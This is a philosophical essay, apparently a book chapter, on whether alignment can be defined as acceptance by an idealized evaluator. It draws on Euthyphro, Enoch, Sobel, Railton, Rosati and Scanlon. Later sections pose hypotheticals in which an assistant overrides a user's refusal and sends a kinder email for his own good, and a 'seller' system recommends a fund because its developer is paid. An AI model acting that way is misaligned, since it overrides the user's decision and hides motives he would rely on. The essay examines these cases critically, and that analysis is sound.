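Euthyphro has therefore mentioned something that happens to holy things without explaining what holiness is. But he accepts step 2 without an argument. Someone who thinks the gods' love makes things holy could deny step 2 and keep the definition.

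The same question arises for alignment. Suppose that an output is aligned if and only if an idealized evaluator, E*, would accept it. This could be true because E*'s acceptance reveals that the output is aligned, or because it makes the output aligned. A jury's guilty verdict is evidence that the defendant committed the crime, but it makes the defendant a convict. If the jury never made a mistake, the people who had committed the crimes and the convicts would be exactly the same people, those it found guilty. Similarly, we couldn't tell from a complete list of the outputs E* accepts whether its acceptance reveals alignment or creates it.

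### The dilemma for alignment

The problem for the definition can be set out in five steps:

1. An output is aligned if and only if E* would accept it.
2. Either E* would accept the output because it is aligned, or the output is aligned because E* would accept it.
3. If E* would accept it because it is aligned, then alignment is something other than acceptance, and E* is an instrument for detecting it.
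4. If it is aligned because E* would accept it, then E* has nothing to get right. E* needs no reasons for accepting it, and nothing explains why an informed evaluator is better than an ignorant one.
5. So the definition either doesn't say what alignment is or can't justify idealizing the evaluator.

Step 2 may leave out the possibility that a third fact, such as the patient's safety, explains both the alignment and the acceptance. But alignment would then depend on something other than acceptance, so this doesn't help the defender.

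The defender has a better chance with step 4. E* can have good reasons for rejecting the warfarin plan, for example that the patient would bleed. This is a fact about the plan, and E* can respond to it even if there is no fact about whether the plan is aligned until E* judges it. But the definition doesn't require E* to have such reasons. If E* accepted plans by tossing a coin, the plans that came up heads would be aligned. The defender will want to exclude the coin, but then has to explain why some ways of judging are better than others if none is more accurate.

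### Why idealize?

Enoch (2005) raises this question in *Why idealize?* for every theory on which values or reasons depend on how somebody would respond under improved conditions. He uses the comparison of reading a watch. Someone who wants to know the time has a good reason to make sure the watch's battery is charged, because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. But if the watch's reading determined the time, a watch with a weak battery would be just as right as any other.

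Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, sorts Enoch's discussion into four possible rationales for idealizing:

- **Accuracy.** Better conditions make responses more accurate. The watch example shows that this works only if there is something independent for the responses to be accurate about.
- **Better results.** A woman may desperately want to marry her high school sweetheart without knowing that they are incompatible. A theory that refers to her informed desires avoids saying that the marriage would be good for her. Enoch replies that many theories could be adjusted to give the right results, so a good theory needs something else in its favour.
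- **Ordinary practice.** People who aren't sure whether something would be good for them try to learn more about it and imagine it more vividly. Enoch thinks they do this because they believe, perhaps without realizing it, that they are detecting values that exist independently of their responses.
- **Revision.** A philosopher could admit that ordinary thought assumes independent values, argue that there aren't any, and propose a replacement that keeps as much of the practice as possible.

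Enoch supports his objection about ordinary practice with an invented theory of religion, discussed in Jurjako's *Normative Reasons from a Naturalistic Point of View* (2024). An atheist proposes that an action is religiously required if and only if a prophet in ideal conditions would sense that it is. Believers may well trust prophets more in some conditions than in others, but they do so because they think there are religious obligations for prophets to discover. The atheist can't use the believers' practice as evidence for a theory that rejects that belief.

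Enoch concedes that his arguments don't defeat the revisionary approach, though he doesn't say it succeeds. Sobel points out that this is a considerable concession, because many leading defenders of idealized theories had presented them as revisions. The concession may be even more important for alignment, since "aligned" is a much newer word than "good" and easier to redefine.

### Ice cream

Sobel thinks Enoch missed the best rationale. Suppose testers want to find out which flavour of ice cream someone likes best. They might have her cleanse her palate between flavours, make sure she is about equally hungry each time, and vary the order in case toothpaste spoils the taste of the first sample. They can do all this without knowing which flavour she will prefer, so they aren't rigging the test. The precautions give her an accurate impression of each flavour, and the one she then likes best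 is her favourite.

The independent fact here is what the ice cream tastes like, not how good it is. According to Sobel, people who are wrong about what an option is like want the option as they imagine it and, in a sense, don't want the option itself. Information corrects this mismatch, so someone who thinks that desires determine what is good for a person has a reason to care about information.

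This would help the output-based definition with the family doctor. The doctor who accepted fluconazole with warfarin accepted a plan they imagined to be harmless. Once they know about the interaction, they judge the actual plan. The defender can therefore call the earlier acceptance defective without assuming the plan was already misaligned.

But Sobel's rationale supports only improvements that give evaluators a more accurate picture of the output. It justifies giving them a drug database, an afternoon to read the plan and a vivid idea of what a serious bleed is like, but not making them impartial. A landlord may have an accurate picture of a misleading eviction letter, including exactly how it will affect the tenant, and still accept it.

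A fully accurate picture may also be impossible. In earlier work, Sobel argued that nobody could compare all their possible first kisses, because after the first few they could no longer experience one as someone who had never been kissed. An evaluator who has read ten thousand health answers may similarly be unable to read the next one as a frightened patient would.

Enoch wasn't persuaded. His reply, *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*, repeats that philosophers who base values on our responses rarely count all our actual responses and instead privilege some of them. One can also ask why Sobel's proposal should privilege accurate responses. Sobel grants that people can want something while misinformed about it, and a doctor who signs a plan under the same conditions has still accepted it in the ordinary sense of the word. The definition of alignment could refer to this ordinary acceptance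 or only to acceptance based on accurate information.

Sobel prefers the accurate kind on the grounds that if something is good for a person because they want it, that very thing should be what they want. The same goes for an output and the evaluator who accepts it. This seems a good answer to the charge that giving E information is arbitrary, but it doesn't resolve the case of the landlord's letter.

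### A red car under orange light

Jurjako defends idealization in a different way, by comparing reasons with colours. On one view, an object is red if and only if it tends to produce a certain experience in people with normal vision under normal viewing conditions, and it is red *because* it tends to produce that experience. This view has some scientific support. Different mixtures of wavelengths can look exactly the same, and hues form a circle while wavelengths lie along a line, so it is hard to identify each colour with a single physical property of light. Jurjako doesn't insist that this view is correct, because the comparison only requires it to be respectable.

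A red BMW might look blue under orange lighting. Someone who waits for daylight before deciding what colour it is has idealized their viewing conditions, and they have an excellent reason to do so even if colours depend on how things look to people. The car's colour only has to be independent of how the car looks to them now, not of how it would look to anyone in any conditions. Jurjako thinks Enoch wrongly infers the second kind of independence from the first. Jurjako points out that someone who stopped thinking that redness was a property of objects themselves could go on checking colours in exactly the same way.

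Suppose "aligned" means "acceptable to this pharmacologist when rested", and the pharmacologist accepts a treatment plan at the end of a double shift. Rereading the plan in the morning would be sensible, because the tired verdict could differ from the rested one and so be wrong. Step 4 of the dilemma is therefore too strong. Actual people's verdicts can be mistaken because they can differ from E*'s, even though there is no further standard that E*'s own verdict has to meet.

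This explains why people should move closer to the conditions named in the definition, but not why the definition names those conditions. If "aligned" meant "acceptable to this pharmacologist on a Tuesday", someone judging a plan on Monday would have the same kind of reason to wait until Tuesday.

Jurjako suggests that daylight counts as normal for seeing colours because people recognize objects by colour most reliably in daylight, and colour vision probably evolved because it helped with tasks such as finding food and mates. There is no comparable reason to treat a rested pharmacologist with a drug database as the normal evaluator. Jurjako also acknowledges that people's desires and styles of reasoning vary much more than their colour vision. Two idealized versions of Nora may never agree about the malaria charity, whereas people who argue about the BMW's colour will almost certainly agree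 when they see it in the morning.

One can avoid the question by not idealizing the evaluator. Reitsma (2026), in *Proceduralist Subjectivism and the Phenomenology of Practical Life*, argues for a simpler subjectivism than Jurjako's, without the idealized agent. But if alignment is defined by what evaluators accept as they are, then the verdict of the doctor who has never heard of the interaction determines whether the output is aligned.

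### Three questions about one plan

The dilemma assumes that one answer will do for a whole output. A treatment plan raises several different questions, though, and acceptance may have a different role in each:

| Question about the plan | What acceptance does |
|---|---|
| Will the two drugs together cause bleeding? | reveals the answer |
| Should the patient's medicine taste of orange or cherry? | makes one answer right |
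| May the doctor hide the risk of bleeding so that the patient agrees to the treatment? | disputed |

**Matters of fact.** Socrates remarks that people settle disagreements about numbers by arithmetic and disagreements about weight with scales. The comparison with the watch fits such cases. Nobody's acceptance makes a combination of drugs safe, and the evaluator needs information to judge whether it is safe, just as the watch needs a charged battery to show the right time. For this part of the plan, the definition could leave out the evaluator and refer directly to the risk of bleeding.

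**Matters of taste.** In *How to be a Subjectivist*, a later defence of this approach, Sobel (2017) calls matters of taste its "home turf". If someone knows what flannel and cotton pyjamas are like and prefers flannel, that preference itself gives them a reason to choose flannel. Similarly, if the patient has tried both flavours and likes cherry better, no further fact could make orange the right choice. The patient could still be wrong before trying them, so idealization has a use here too. But the evaluator has to be this patient, and it doesn't matter which flavour an impartial observer would enjoy. The length and tone of a chatbot's answers are often matters of taste in this sense.

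Socrates thinks people become enemies over right and wrong because they have nothing like scales to settle the dispute. Sobel doubts that attitudes determine what is morally required, "for just the reasons Socrates outlined". It seems wrong to steal a homeless person's shoes on a very cold night, however little the thief cares.

A defender of ideal observer theories can reply that the thief is the wrong evaluator, and that an impartial observer would disapprove. But we can ask Euthyphro's question about the observer too. If the observer disapproves because the theft is cruel, its cruelty seems to have already made it wrong. To avoid this conclusion, the defender has to say that cruelty matters only because such an observer would object to it. Some philosophers in the Kantian tradition argue instead that anyone who deliberated well enough would end up caring about morality, whatever they cared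 about before. Sobel finds this unlikely, because immorality seems "mean and selfish" but not necessarily incoherent.

It isn't clear whether most people think of moral truths as independent of attitudes. In a study that Jurjako cites, about 60% of participants classed stem cell research, assisted suicide and first-trimester abortion as moral issues, but most of them thought that disagreements about these issues were a matter of personal opinion. This may suggest that people don't always think of moral truths that way. Sun (2026) warns in *Why Endorse Response-Dependent Theories?* that such studies are hard to interpret, because people who say that both sides of a moral disagreement can be right may only mean that an act can be permissible in one situation and not in another.

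The dilemma is therefore less damaging for an evaluator who judges only matters of taste. A hospital can let patients' acceptance settle the flavour of a medicine and treat their acceptance of the dose as weak evidence at best that the dose is right. But it can't avoid the dispute about hiding the risk of bleeding, which is the kind of question philosophers introduced ideal observers for.

### What the improvements presuppose

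Idealizing E can mean correcting E's beliefs about the output or correcting E's values, and arguments for the first don't automatically support the second. The philosopher Dale Dorsey complains more generally that critics and defenders of idealization have both failed to recognize that it can play very different roles.

Sobel distinguishes two kinds of idealization. A *substantive* idealization requires E to want what is worth wanting. A *procedural* idealization improves how E forms preferences, for instance by making them coherent or basing them on accurate forecasts, and doesn't directly rule out any option. For a similar reason, Firth did not give his ideal observer ethical knowledge.

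A procedure can be neutral between options and still be a bad one. Sobel notes that a theory could privilege what people want on Tuesdays, while wearing a hat, or on heroin. None of these conditions presupposes that some things are worthier of desire than others, but all of them seem arbitrary. Sobel excludes them by requiring the procedure to reveal what the person genuinely cares about. That requirement is sensible for deciding what would be good for the landlord, but less helpful when he is judging a letter to his tenant, because he may genuinely care only about the rent.

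People therefore usually add other improvements to the list. We can test whether an improvement already contains values by asking whether people with different values could agree on who has it.

| E is ... | Could they agree? | What they would have to settle first |
|---|---|---|
| informed about drug interactions | yes, by testing E | which facts the test should cover |
| consistent | mostly | which differences between two plans matter |
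| unbiased | only in clear cases | whose interests count, and how much |
| reasonable | only in clear cases | how much risk justifies a precaution |
| wise | hardly | what is worth wanting |

On almost any view, a rater who prefers a false answer because it has bullet points is biased. It is harder to say whether an evaluator is biased if it gives a tenant's home more weight than the landlord's rent. The landlord may call this a bias while the tenant thinks the weighting is right, even if they agree about everything the letter will do. To settle the question, we need to know how much a home should count against a month's rent, which is one of the things we wanted to learn from the evaluator.

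So the objection that idealization presupposes values is largely correct for the last three rows. But the definition needn't be circular if it explains "reasonable" without mentioning alignment, for example by using Hand's formula with a stated severity for each harm.

Jurjako takes a similar position about reasons. On his account, a fact is a reason for someone to do something if and only if they are disposed to do it on the basis of that fact when they are rational. In *Revisiting Normative Reasons from a Naturalistic Point of View* (2026), he replies to critics that he doesn't have to reduce rationality to facts that involve no norms. He relies on a thin notion of rationality, close to choosing effective means to one's ends, and accepts that rational people who want different things may come to different conclusions. A definition of alignment can likewise be informative without being free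 of values, but anyone who proposes such a definition can't claim to have left the choice of values to the evaluator.

They could keep the idealization purely procedural and accept whatever E* wants. Sobel discusses the philosopher John Rawls's example of a person who wants to spend her time counting blades of grass. She fully understands what friendship and more meaningful work would be like, and she never regrets her choice. Sobel thinks that, given these details, it is no longer so clear that she would be better off going back to the cocktail party. An AI assistant that helped her count would be aligned by her idealized standards.

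The philosopher Derek Parfit's example of someone who doesn't care now about agony they will suffer later is harder to accept. Sobel answers it by adding to the procedure the principle that people who deliberate ideally care now about what they will care about later, after deliberating equally well. He considers this principle procedural because it doesn't say what anyone should care about in the first place, but it gives later concerns authority over present ones. The woman who likes to make her own decisions could object to that on her first day with the steward if she expects to come to prefer being told what to do, even on careful reflection. Asking an idealized version of her whether to include the principle wouldn't help, for the reason Carlsmith gave about Nora.

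### "Aligned" as a technical term

A developer might reply that this matters for "holy" and "good" but not for "aligned", a technical term that engineers can define as they like. Suppose the developer stipulates that a treatment plan is aligned if and only if three pharmacologists with a drug database and an afternoon to review the plan would accept it. Their acceptance then makes a plan aligned, because that is what the word now means. The developer can also explain why the panel should be informed, by saying that informed panels are more useful to hospitals. This seems to be a version of the revisionary approach that Enoch's arguments do not rule out.

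Laws contain many definitions of this kind. In many countries people become adults at 18, however mature they are, so the law can't be mistaken about who is legally an adult. But people can still argue that 18 is the wrong age, usually by talking about maturity. Likewise, if the panel accepted a plan that killed a patient, the developer would want a different panel because the patient died. Like the doctor who learns of the drug interaction, the developer has a standard besides acceptance.

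Sun raises a related worry about redefining moral reasons so that they depend on people's attitudes. People may have wanted the concept to talk about things that matter regardless of anyone's attitudes, and the revised concept would no longer serve that purpose. Jurjako defends revision in general by arguing that it can leave most ordinary judgments true. For example, ripe tomatoes are still red after people adopt the new theory of colour.

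Whether the same holds for "aligned" depends on how often the panel accepts dangerous plans, which can't be determined by definition. Hospitals want to know whether a system is aligned mainly so they can tell whether it is safe to use. Under the stipulated definition, an aligned system is safe to use only if what the panel would accept is safe, and a hospital that doesn't read the definition will probably assume that it is. The developer could prevent this misunderstanding by dropping the word "aligned" and reporting that three pharmacologists with a drug database had accepted the plans.

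## Why an actual person should care what an idealized evaluator accepts

A patient who refuses a treatment may hear that a fully informed version of themselves would accept it. They can believe this and still ask why it should matter to them, since the informed version doesn't exist and won't undergo the treatment. Philosophers have mostly asked this question about a person's own good. It is a problem for anyone who thinks that what is good for people depends on their desires, but that people often desire the wrong things because they lack information.

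### Lonnie and the milk

On a full-information account, what is good for a person is what they would want if fully informed. In Brandt's 1979 version, people are better off the more they get what their fully informed selves would desire. Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, illustrates his version with Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and craves milk. Lonnie is dehydrated but doesn't know it, and milk would make him worse. Railton imagines *Lonnie-Plus*, Lonnie with complete and vivid knowledge of his body, history and surroundings, and no tendency to choose bad means to his ends. Lonnie-Plus would want Lonnie to want clear fluids, so clear fluids are good for Lonnie even though he wants milk.

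Railton thinks the fluids are good for Lonnie because of facts about Lonnie, such as his dehydration and his tastes, not because of Lonnie-Plus's wishes. Those wishes reveal what is good for Lonnie because Lonnie-Plus is responding to the same facts. Railton compares him to somebody who knows all the relevant physics and estimates how likely a uranium sample is to decay at a certain rate. The physics explains the estimate, just as the facts about Lonnie explain Lonnie-Plus's wishes.

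But Railton also thinks that a person's good must matter to that person. Fanciullo's *Alienation, Engagement, and Welfare* quotes another 1986 paper, in which Railton argues that nothing can be intrinsically valuable for someone unless it is linked to what would appeal to him "if he were rational and aware". Railton says that a theory on which someone's good might not attract him even under those conditions would offer "an intolerably alienated conception" of it.

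The words "if he were rational and aware" weaken this constraint a good deal, because they allow something to be good for Lonnie even if it does not appeal to him today. Railton connects it to the actual Lonnie through a claim about psychology. If Lonnie learned that a fully informed version of himself would want him not to want milk, he would presumably feel that this counted against drinking it, even if he still craved it. This seems true of most people with an upset stomach. Railton admits that reason and logic may not require this reaction.

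Philosophers also disagree about how close the connection has to be. On a common reading, something is good for you only if you value that very thing. Fanciullo thinks this is too strict, because babies and dogs probably can't value anything, yet health is good for them. He proposes that you only need some positive feeling *in connection with* the thing. Ann has a tedious job, a family that manipulates her and a religion that shames her. She has no positive feeling in connection with any of them, so it would be absurd to insist that they are good for her. In Sobel's example, someone has no desire for pineapple but would love the taste. If an AI assistant ordered pineapple for this person, it might meet Fanciullo's condition when they first tasted it, but not when they saw the order on the screen.

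### The conditional fallacy

Railton asks what Lonnie-Plus would want *for Lonnie*, not what Lonnie-Plus would want for himself. The LessWrong writer crazy88 and a co-author explain why with an example. Someone who wants to see a film should look up when it starts, but a fully informed version of that person already knows and so has no desire to check. If a person's good were whatever their informed self would want for itself, looking up the time would not be good for them. The same goes for buying a map or getting a second opinion.

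This mistake is an instance of the *conditional fallacy*, a name that comes from a 1978 paper by the philosopher Robert Shope. It consists in explaining a fact about an actual situation by what would happen under some condition, when that condition would itself alter the fact. Here, supplying the information removes the need for information. Theorists therefore moved from one formula to another:

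- **Informed desire:** x is good for A if A would want x when fully informed.
- **Ideal adviser:** x is good for A if a fully informed version of A would want the actual A, in A's actual condition, to want x.

*Internalism, (Super)fragile Reasons, and the Conditional Fallacy* gives Sobel's reason for the change to an adviser: reasons people have because they are not ideal could otherwise "get lost or altered". Suikkanen explains that with an adviser, the idealization changes only the person who judges, not the situation being judged.

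Suppose a woman sends a health chatbot a photograph of a mole. About 1 in 50 moles that look like hers are cancerous, and nobody could tell from the photograph whether hers is one of them. The chatbot answers "get this checked", which is surely the best answer available.

| How her informed self judges "get this checked" | If the mole is harmless | If the mole is cancerous |
|---|---|---|
| As something to want for herself | reject: she knows it is harmless | reject: she knows it is cancer and wants treatment |
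| As advice to the actual woman | probably reject: the visit would find nothing | accept: she needs a diagnosis |
| As advice to the actual woman, based only on the photograph | accept | accept |

Under the informed-desire formula, the chatbot's answer is unacceptable whatever the mole turns out to be. Under the adviser formula, the answer is acceptable for the woman with cancer, but the same answer is still unacceptable for the other 49 women, unless peace of mind is worth a morning at the clinic. The adviser formula therefore avoids the conditional fallacy but still relies on hindsight. In the last row, the judge may consider only what the system could have known, a restriction like the one Christiano suggested for the agent at the bridge.

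*Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires* (Shemmer 2011) raises another difficulty with how the adviser decides what to recommend. If John wants his neighbour to clean their shared path more often, his desire reflects his own goals, not what is good for the neighbour. Likewise, if an informed self wanted leisure for himself and hard work for his actual self, we would suspect him of cruelty. The adviser evidently has to be benevolent. But being benevolent means wanting what is good for someone, and the account was supposed to explain what is good for someone.

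Railton also noticed that the adviser may be psychologically unable to set aside his own desires when he considers what to want in the actual person's place, so making him better informed may change what we are trying to measure.

### An adviser with other feelings

The philosopher Connie Rosati's 1995 paper, *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, argues against appeals to ideal advisers. Norlin (1995), a review of the paper, sets out two arguments.

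First, the adviser may care about things the actual person doesn't. Norlin's example is a woman who freely points out her friends' faults. To know fully what this is like for them, her adviser has to feel their discomfort, which takes empathy. If the woman has none, an empathetic adviser's wishes may not move her. Similarly, someone who hates chocolate needn't order chocolate pie merely because an imaginary chocolate-loving self would want her to. The woman could object, in Rosati's words, that the fully informed person is "not really her".

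This argument assumes that something can be good for people only if they are able to care about it. Sarch (2011) examines five arguments that Rosati gives for this assumption and concludes that none works. Norlin treats it as an empirical question whether real people would care what their advisers wanted. How many would care is an empirical question, but a definition meant to apply to everybody also has to deal with the person who wouldn't. According to Shemmer, Rosati herself wasn't sure how strong the argument was. She allows that an informed standpoint can have authority over us if it addresses the concerns that made us seek it.

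Rosati's other argument is that the adviser couldn't exist, or at least that nobody can coherently imagine one. Choosing between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of "resolute obtuseness" changes your tastes, unlike choosing between licorice and peach ice cream, because you either cultivate certain sensibilities or let them die. To appreciate one of these lives fully, you already have to be a certain sort of person. An adviser who could appreciate both would have to be so changeable that they had no settled personality from which to prefer either. Norlin replies that this shows only that such an adviser is very hard to imagine.

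Sobel had made a similar case in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994). Suppose that some lives can be judged only by living them. If the adviser lived them one after another, each life would affect how it experienced the next. The adviser could instead forget each life before starting another and recover all the memories at the end. But as crazy88 and the co-author report the argument, somebody who suddenly remembers all these lives may see them very differently from anyone who lived just one. The adviser might go insane. It might also decide that the actual person, with such a limited life, would be better off dead, as people sometimes think they would be after a severe brain injury.

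Gwern's *Against utilitarianism* reviews the debate that followed. Don Loeb largely agreed with Sobel in 1995, and added that learning enough could take many lifetimes and that each new piece of information might change the adviser's judgment. Stephen Campbell replied that an adviser could compare lives in pairs and rank them roughly, which is all people expect when they compare ice creams. Anton Tupa argued that an adviser could judge a life accurately without adopting the viewpoint of the person living it. Gwern dismisses the worries about madness and contempt as anthropomorphism, since a sufficiently powerful mind needn't share human weaknesses. But Rosati's first argument applies more strongly as the adviser becomes less like a human.

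Bykvist, in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, would do without the neutral adviser. He judges a life by how you feel about it while you are leading it, and treats how you would have felt about it had you never led it as irrelevant. That seems sensible for most lives. But for the woman who likes to make her own decisions, it brings back the problem with the coach and the steward, because she would be content with whichever assistant had shaped her.

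An adviser can judge most outputs without comparing whole lives. Rejecting the warfarin plan, for example, doesn't require having lived as both a monk and a gambler. The objection does matter for advice about careers, marriage or how much to rely on an assistant, where people might most want to know what a wiser version of themselves would say.

crazy88 and the co-author suggest a way round it for Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition. An AI could simulate many versions of a person and let them vote and trade. They think the result might be good enough as *evidence* of what the person values, even if it fails as an account of what value is. Someone who defines alignment as the adviser's acceptance can't say the same, because on that view there is nothing further for the vote to be evidence of.

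### David and the music festival

In *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*, Zhuang (2025) raises a related objection that doesn't rely on strange advisers. David is miserable in a foreign country and thinks of turning on the radio, which has only boring news. He doesn't know about a music festival near his apartment. Suppose that listening to music is good for him in itself. Zhuang considers three possible ways to tell that an idealized David would want the actual David to go to the festival.

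1. Nobody can tell without already knowing that music is good for David. The account is then in danger of being circular.
2. We can tell from his present desires, because he is already a fan. But then his good depends on his current state of mind, which Railton wanted to avoid, and the answer leaves out people who would love music but have never heard any.
3. We can tell because the idealized David would become a fan. But the actual David may feel nothing for music, and a fan's interests give him no reason to go.

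The circularity objection seems weak, because there can be a fact about what David would want even if nobody can predict it. Zhuang answers that the account would then rest on personal desires that it hasn't explained. Dependence on David's state of mind is a problem for Railton, who wants facts about value to be independent of what people think, but anyone who defines alignment by a user's acceptance has already made it depend on the user's state of mind.

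The third answer is the one that matters for alignment, and it is close to Rosati's first argument. Railton has a partial reply, since the idealized David has to consider the actual David's condition. If the idealized David knows that the actual one would be bored at the festival, he will recommend something else. If the actual David would enjoy himself at the festival, the advice does engage him, but only once he is there.

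### When the user says no

Sometimes a conflict between a user and the user's idealized self disappears when we ask what the idealized self would recommend for the actual user, rather than what it would prefer for itself. The Swedish philosopher Egonsson (2006) imagines a parent whose daughter wants a hard rock record. The parent believes that classical music would give her deeper experiences if she gave it a chance, but knows that she won't. Her informed self would prefer the classical record, but would recommend the hard rock if it knew that she would never play the classical one. A music app that replaced her playlist with string quartets would make the mistake of following her informed self's preference instead of its recommendation.

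In other cases, a person and their ideal adviser still disagree. Suppose Ivo asks an AI assistant to email a friend a complete list of the faults in her novel. The assistant drafts a shorter, kinder message, and Ivo rejects it. His ideal adviser, who can feel what the friend would feel and knows that the list would end the friendship, would accept the kinder draft. The system is therefore misaligned if Ivo is the reference evaluator, but aligned if the adviser is, provided the adviser also accepts everything else the system does.

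One could reasonably say that it is aligned *with Ivo* in that it serves his interests, if he really would be better off with the friend. But he asked for something else, and he may not recognize the standard by which the kinder draft is better. He has two possible complaints, which people easily confuse.

Ivo might complain that the standard is *alien*, because he doesn't care about what his adviser cares about. He could make this complaint even if the assistant only shows him the draft and tells him that a better-informed Ivo would send it. Or he might complain of *paternalism*, if the assistant sends the kinder message against his wishes and for his own good. This second complaint doesn't depend on the standard being alien. A smoker may wholeheartedly agree that his informed self would want him to stop, and still object when his assistant cancels his cigarette order.

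Giving Ivo the last word would deal with the paternalism, but the definition would still measure his assistant by a standard he doesn't share. An output-based definition can also account for paternalism, because his refusal is part of the context. The adviser could accept showing him the draft but reject sending it after he has said no. But this works only if the adviser cares about Ivo's right to decide, and Shemmer points out that being informed and rational doesn't guarantee that. If the adviser thinks the friendship is worth overriding one refusal, a system that overrides it counts as aligned under the definition.

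### Keeping the adviser recognizable

**One response is to limit the improvements to ones the person could recognize.** Norlin suggests that "full information" could mean everything the person is capable of knowing, instead of everything there is to know, and thinks Rosati might accept such an account. Being fully informed would then not require living a thousand lives. *A defence of informed preference satisfaction theories of welfare* also distinguishes informed preferences from ideal ones and defends theories based on informed preferences.

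This works well for the patient on warfarin, who can understand the interaction as soon as somebody explains it. It is harder to apply to an interaction that no pharmacologist has discovered. Loeb objected that if the relevant information is only the science of a person's own day, then what is good for them depends on when they live. We can avoid this by including undiscovered facts that the patient would understand if somebody explained them. But if Ivo is incapable of feeling what his friend feels, an adviser limited in the same way will probably send the list. The standard is then no longer alien to Ivo, but that is because the adviser no longer corrects him.

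One answer is to require the person to endorse the conditions of idealization. Ivo might agree in advance that a version of him who knew how his friends felt would be a better judge. This takes up Rosati's remark about the concerns that lead people to seek an informed standpoint. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, argues that people's personal ideals are part of their motivation, even when they conflict with the rest of it. If Ivo would like to be kinder, a kinder adviser reflects something that already motivates him.

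But people endorse conditions without knowing what they entail. Ivo may agree to "knowing all the facts" and protest when this turns out to include feeling his friend's embarrassment. If the protest cancels his endorsement, the standard is what the actual Ivo accepts. If it doesn't, he is bound by an agreement he didn't understand. People can also endorse bad conditions. Someone who trusts a single conspiracy website may think only its readers are well informed. Requiring an *informed* person to endorse the conditions would bring back the circularity that Carlsmith found in asking an idealized Nora how to idealize her.

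Shemmer imagines an informed self who undergoes a religious conversion that the facts permit but don't require. This informed self now wants the actual self to convert too, though that would be unreasonable from the actual self's point of view. Because advice "becomes an imposition" when it can't be justified to the person receiving it, Shemmer proposes that the adviser give only advice it could in principle justify to the actual person, or to somebody that person has good reason to trust.

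This reply excludes the conversion and keeps the warning about warfarin, even for a patient who can't follow the pharmacology but has good reason to trust a pharmacist. It answers the complaint about alien standards better than the other two replies do, because the person gets a reason and not just the news that a hypothetical self approves. Shemmer thinks it has a drawback, since the resulting account no longer matches our ordinary idea of well-being.

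It also matters whether the person *does* accept the explanation or *could reasonably* accept it. If the test is actual acceptance, a persuasive system can pass with a bad explanation, as the flattering models in Cheng and colleagues' experiments might have done. If it is reasonable acceptance, somebody has to decide whom Ivo has good reason to trust, and he may disagree. A good explanation also doesn't make it less paternalistic to send the message after he has refused.

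The assistant could show Ivo the kinder draft beside the list he asked for, tell him how it expects his friend to react, and send whichever he chooses. Ivo could hardly call that an imposition. If he chose the list, his adviser might still reject what the assistant did, since the friendship would be over whether or not the assistant had warned him.

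## Whether a fully informed evaluator would judge reasoning and intentions

Ivo's ideal adviser knows how his friend would react to a complete list of her novel's faults. A fully informed adviser would also know why the assistant wrote a kinder draft. The assistant may have been protecting the friendship or trying to keep the friend as a customer of its developer. The draft is the same either way, but the adviser might judge the assistant differently depending on its motive.

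Suppose Petra asks an AI system where to invest her savings, and a company called Northgate pays the system's developer for every client it gains. One system, the *planner*, ignores the payment, compares the available funds and recommends Northgate's because it suits her best. Another system, the *seller*, recommends Northgate's fund because of the payment, and by luck it is the best fund for her. The two systems write the same words, and Petra earns the same return.

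This leads to an argument against the idealized version of the output-based definition:

1. A fully informed evaluator, E*, knows how a system produced its output.
2. E* would accept some outputs if they came from one process and reject the same outputs if they came from another.
3. So E*'s verdict depends on the process p as well as the output and its context. The verdict function is V(o, c, p), not V(o, c).
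4. Two systems with the same outputs in the same contexts can then differ in alignment, so the definition is no longer output-based.

Step 1 is hard to deny, because how a system arrived at its advice is a non-ethical fact, and Firth's ideal observer knows all non-ethical facts. In Mahran's terms, the planner's advice and the seller's advice lie in different cells for E*. This allows E* to give them different verdicts but doesn't require it. A doctor can tell a plan printed in blue from one printed in black and still accept both. The argument therefore depends on step 2.

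People often judge acts by the reasons and intentions behind them. Smith's spectator judges motives, criminal law distinguishes murder from careless killing, and Christiano wanted his agent to act "for approved reasons". Some philosophers think this habit confuses two different questions.

### May the doctor give the drug?

The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson imagines a dying patient in great pain. The only drug that will relieve the pain will also kill the patient, who wants to take it. The doctor dislikes the patient and relishes the thought of being rid of him. Thomson thinks this attitude is a serious moral fault, but the doctor may still give the drug. If the doctor were not allowed to, the patient would have to wait for a doctor with better intentions. Whether an act is permissible is a separate question from whether it shows the agent to be a bad person.

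T. M. Scanlon discusses the case in his half of *Intention and Permissibility*, which he wrote with Jonathan Dancy. He thinks people confuse the two questions because they use moral principles both to decide what to do and to appraise how somebody decided. If a man breaks a promise for money, we may criticize him for letting the money sway him, but the act was wrong because he had promised. Similarly, anyone deciding whether to recommend the fund to Petra should look at its fees, its risks and her plans. The payment is no reason to recommend the fund, but it doesn't make the fund worse for her.

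Thomson also imagines a pilot who asks whether he may bomb a military facility next to a children's hospital. She finds it absurd to tell him to look inward to find out whether he would be aiming at the facility or the children. McMahan (2009) replies in *Intention, Permissibility, Terrorism, and War* that people who think intentions matter needn't give this advice. Someone who wants to act permissibly usually settles what is permissible before forming an intention. A pilot who already means to kill the children may be asking whether he may drop the bombs *for that reason*, and "no" is a sensible answer.

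The philosopher Frances Kamm argues that the victims can't object to the pilot's intention, because it makes no difference to what happens to them. Petra is in a similar position, since she earns the same return from either system. McMahan responds with a case in which an enemy is about to murder a man. A bystander could save the man only by suffering several broken bones, so it is permissible for the bystander to let him die. It still seems wrong for the bystander to shoot him first so that surgeons can use his organs, even though he would have died anyway. If so, a fact about the agent can matter even when it leaves the victim no worse off. That weakens Kamm's argument, but it doesn't yet show that intentions are among the facts that matter.

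Scanlon himself allows some exceptions. Suppose a man describes his election strategy to a close friend who is secretly planning to run for the same post. It is wrong for her to let him go on, because he is telling her only because he assumes she has no such plan. Lillehammer (2010), in *Scanlon on Intention and Permissibility*, explains that intentions matter in such cases only because of a more basic requirement not to mislead people or exploit their mistakes.

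Petra's case seems to be of this kind. She probably wouldn't follow the advice without checking it if she knew that the system had chosen the fund because of the payment. The seller could correct her assumption by telling her, but its output would then differ from the planner's. As long as both systems write the same words, she is relying on a false assumption only if she is using the seller. So even on Scanlon's view, the process can affect whether the advice is acceptable.

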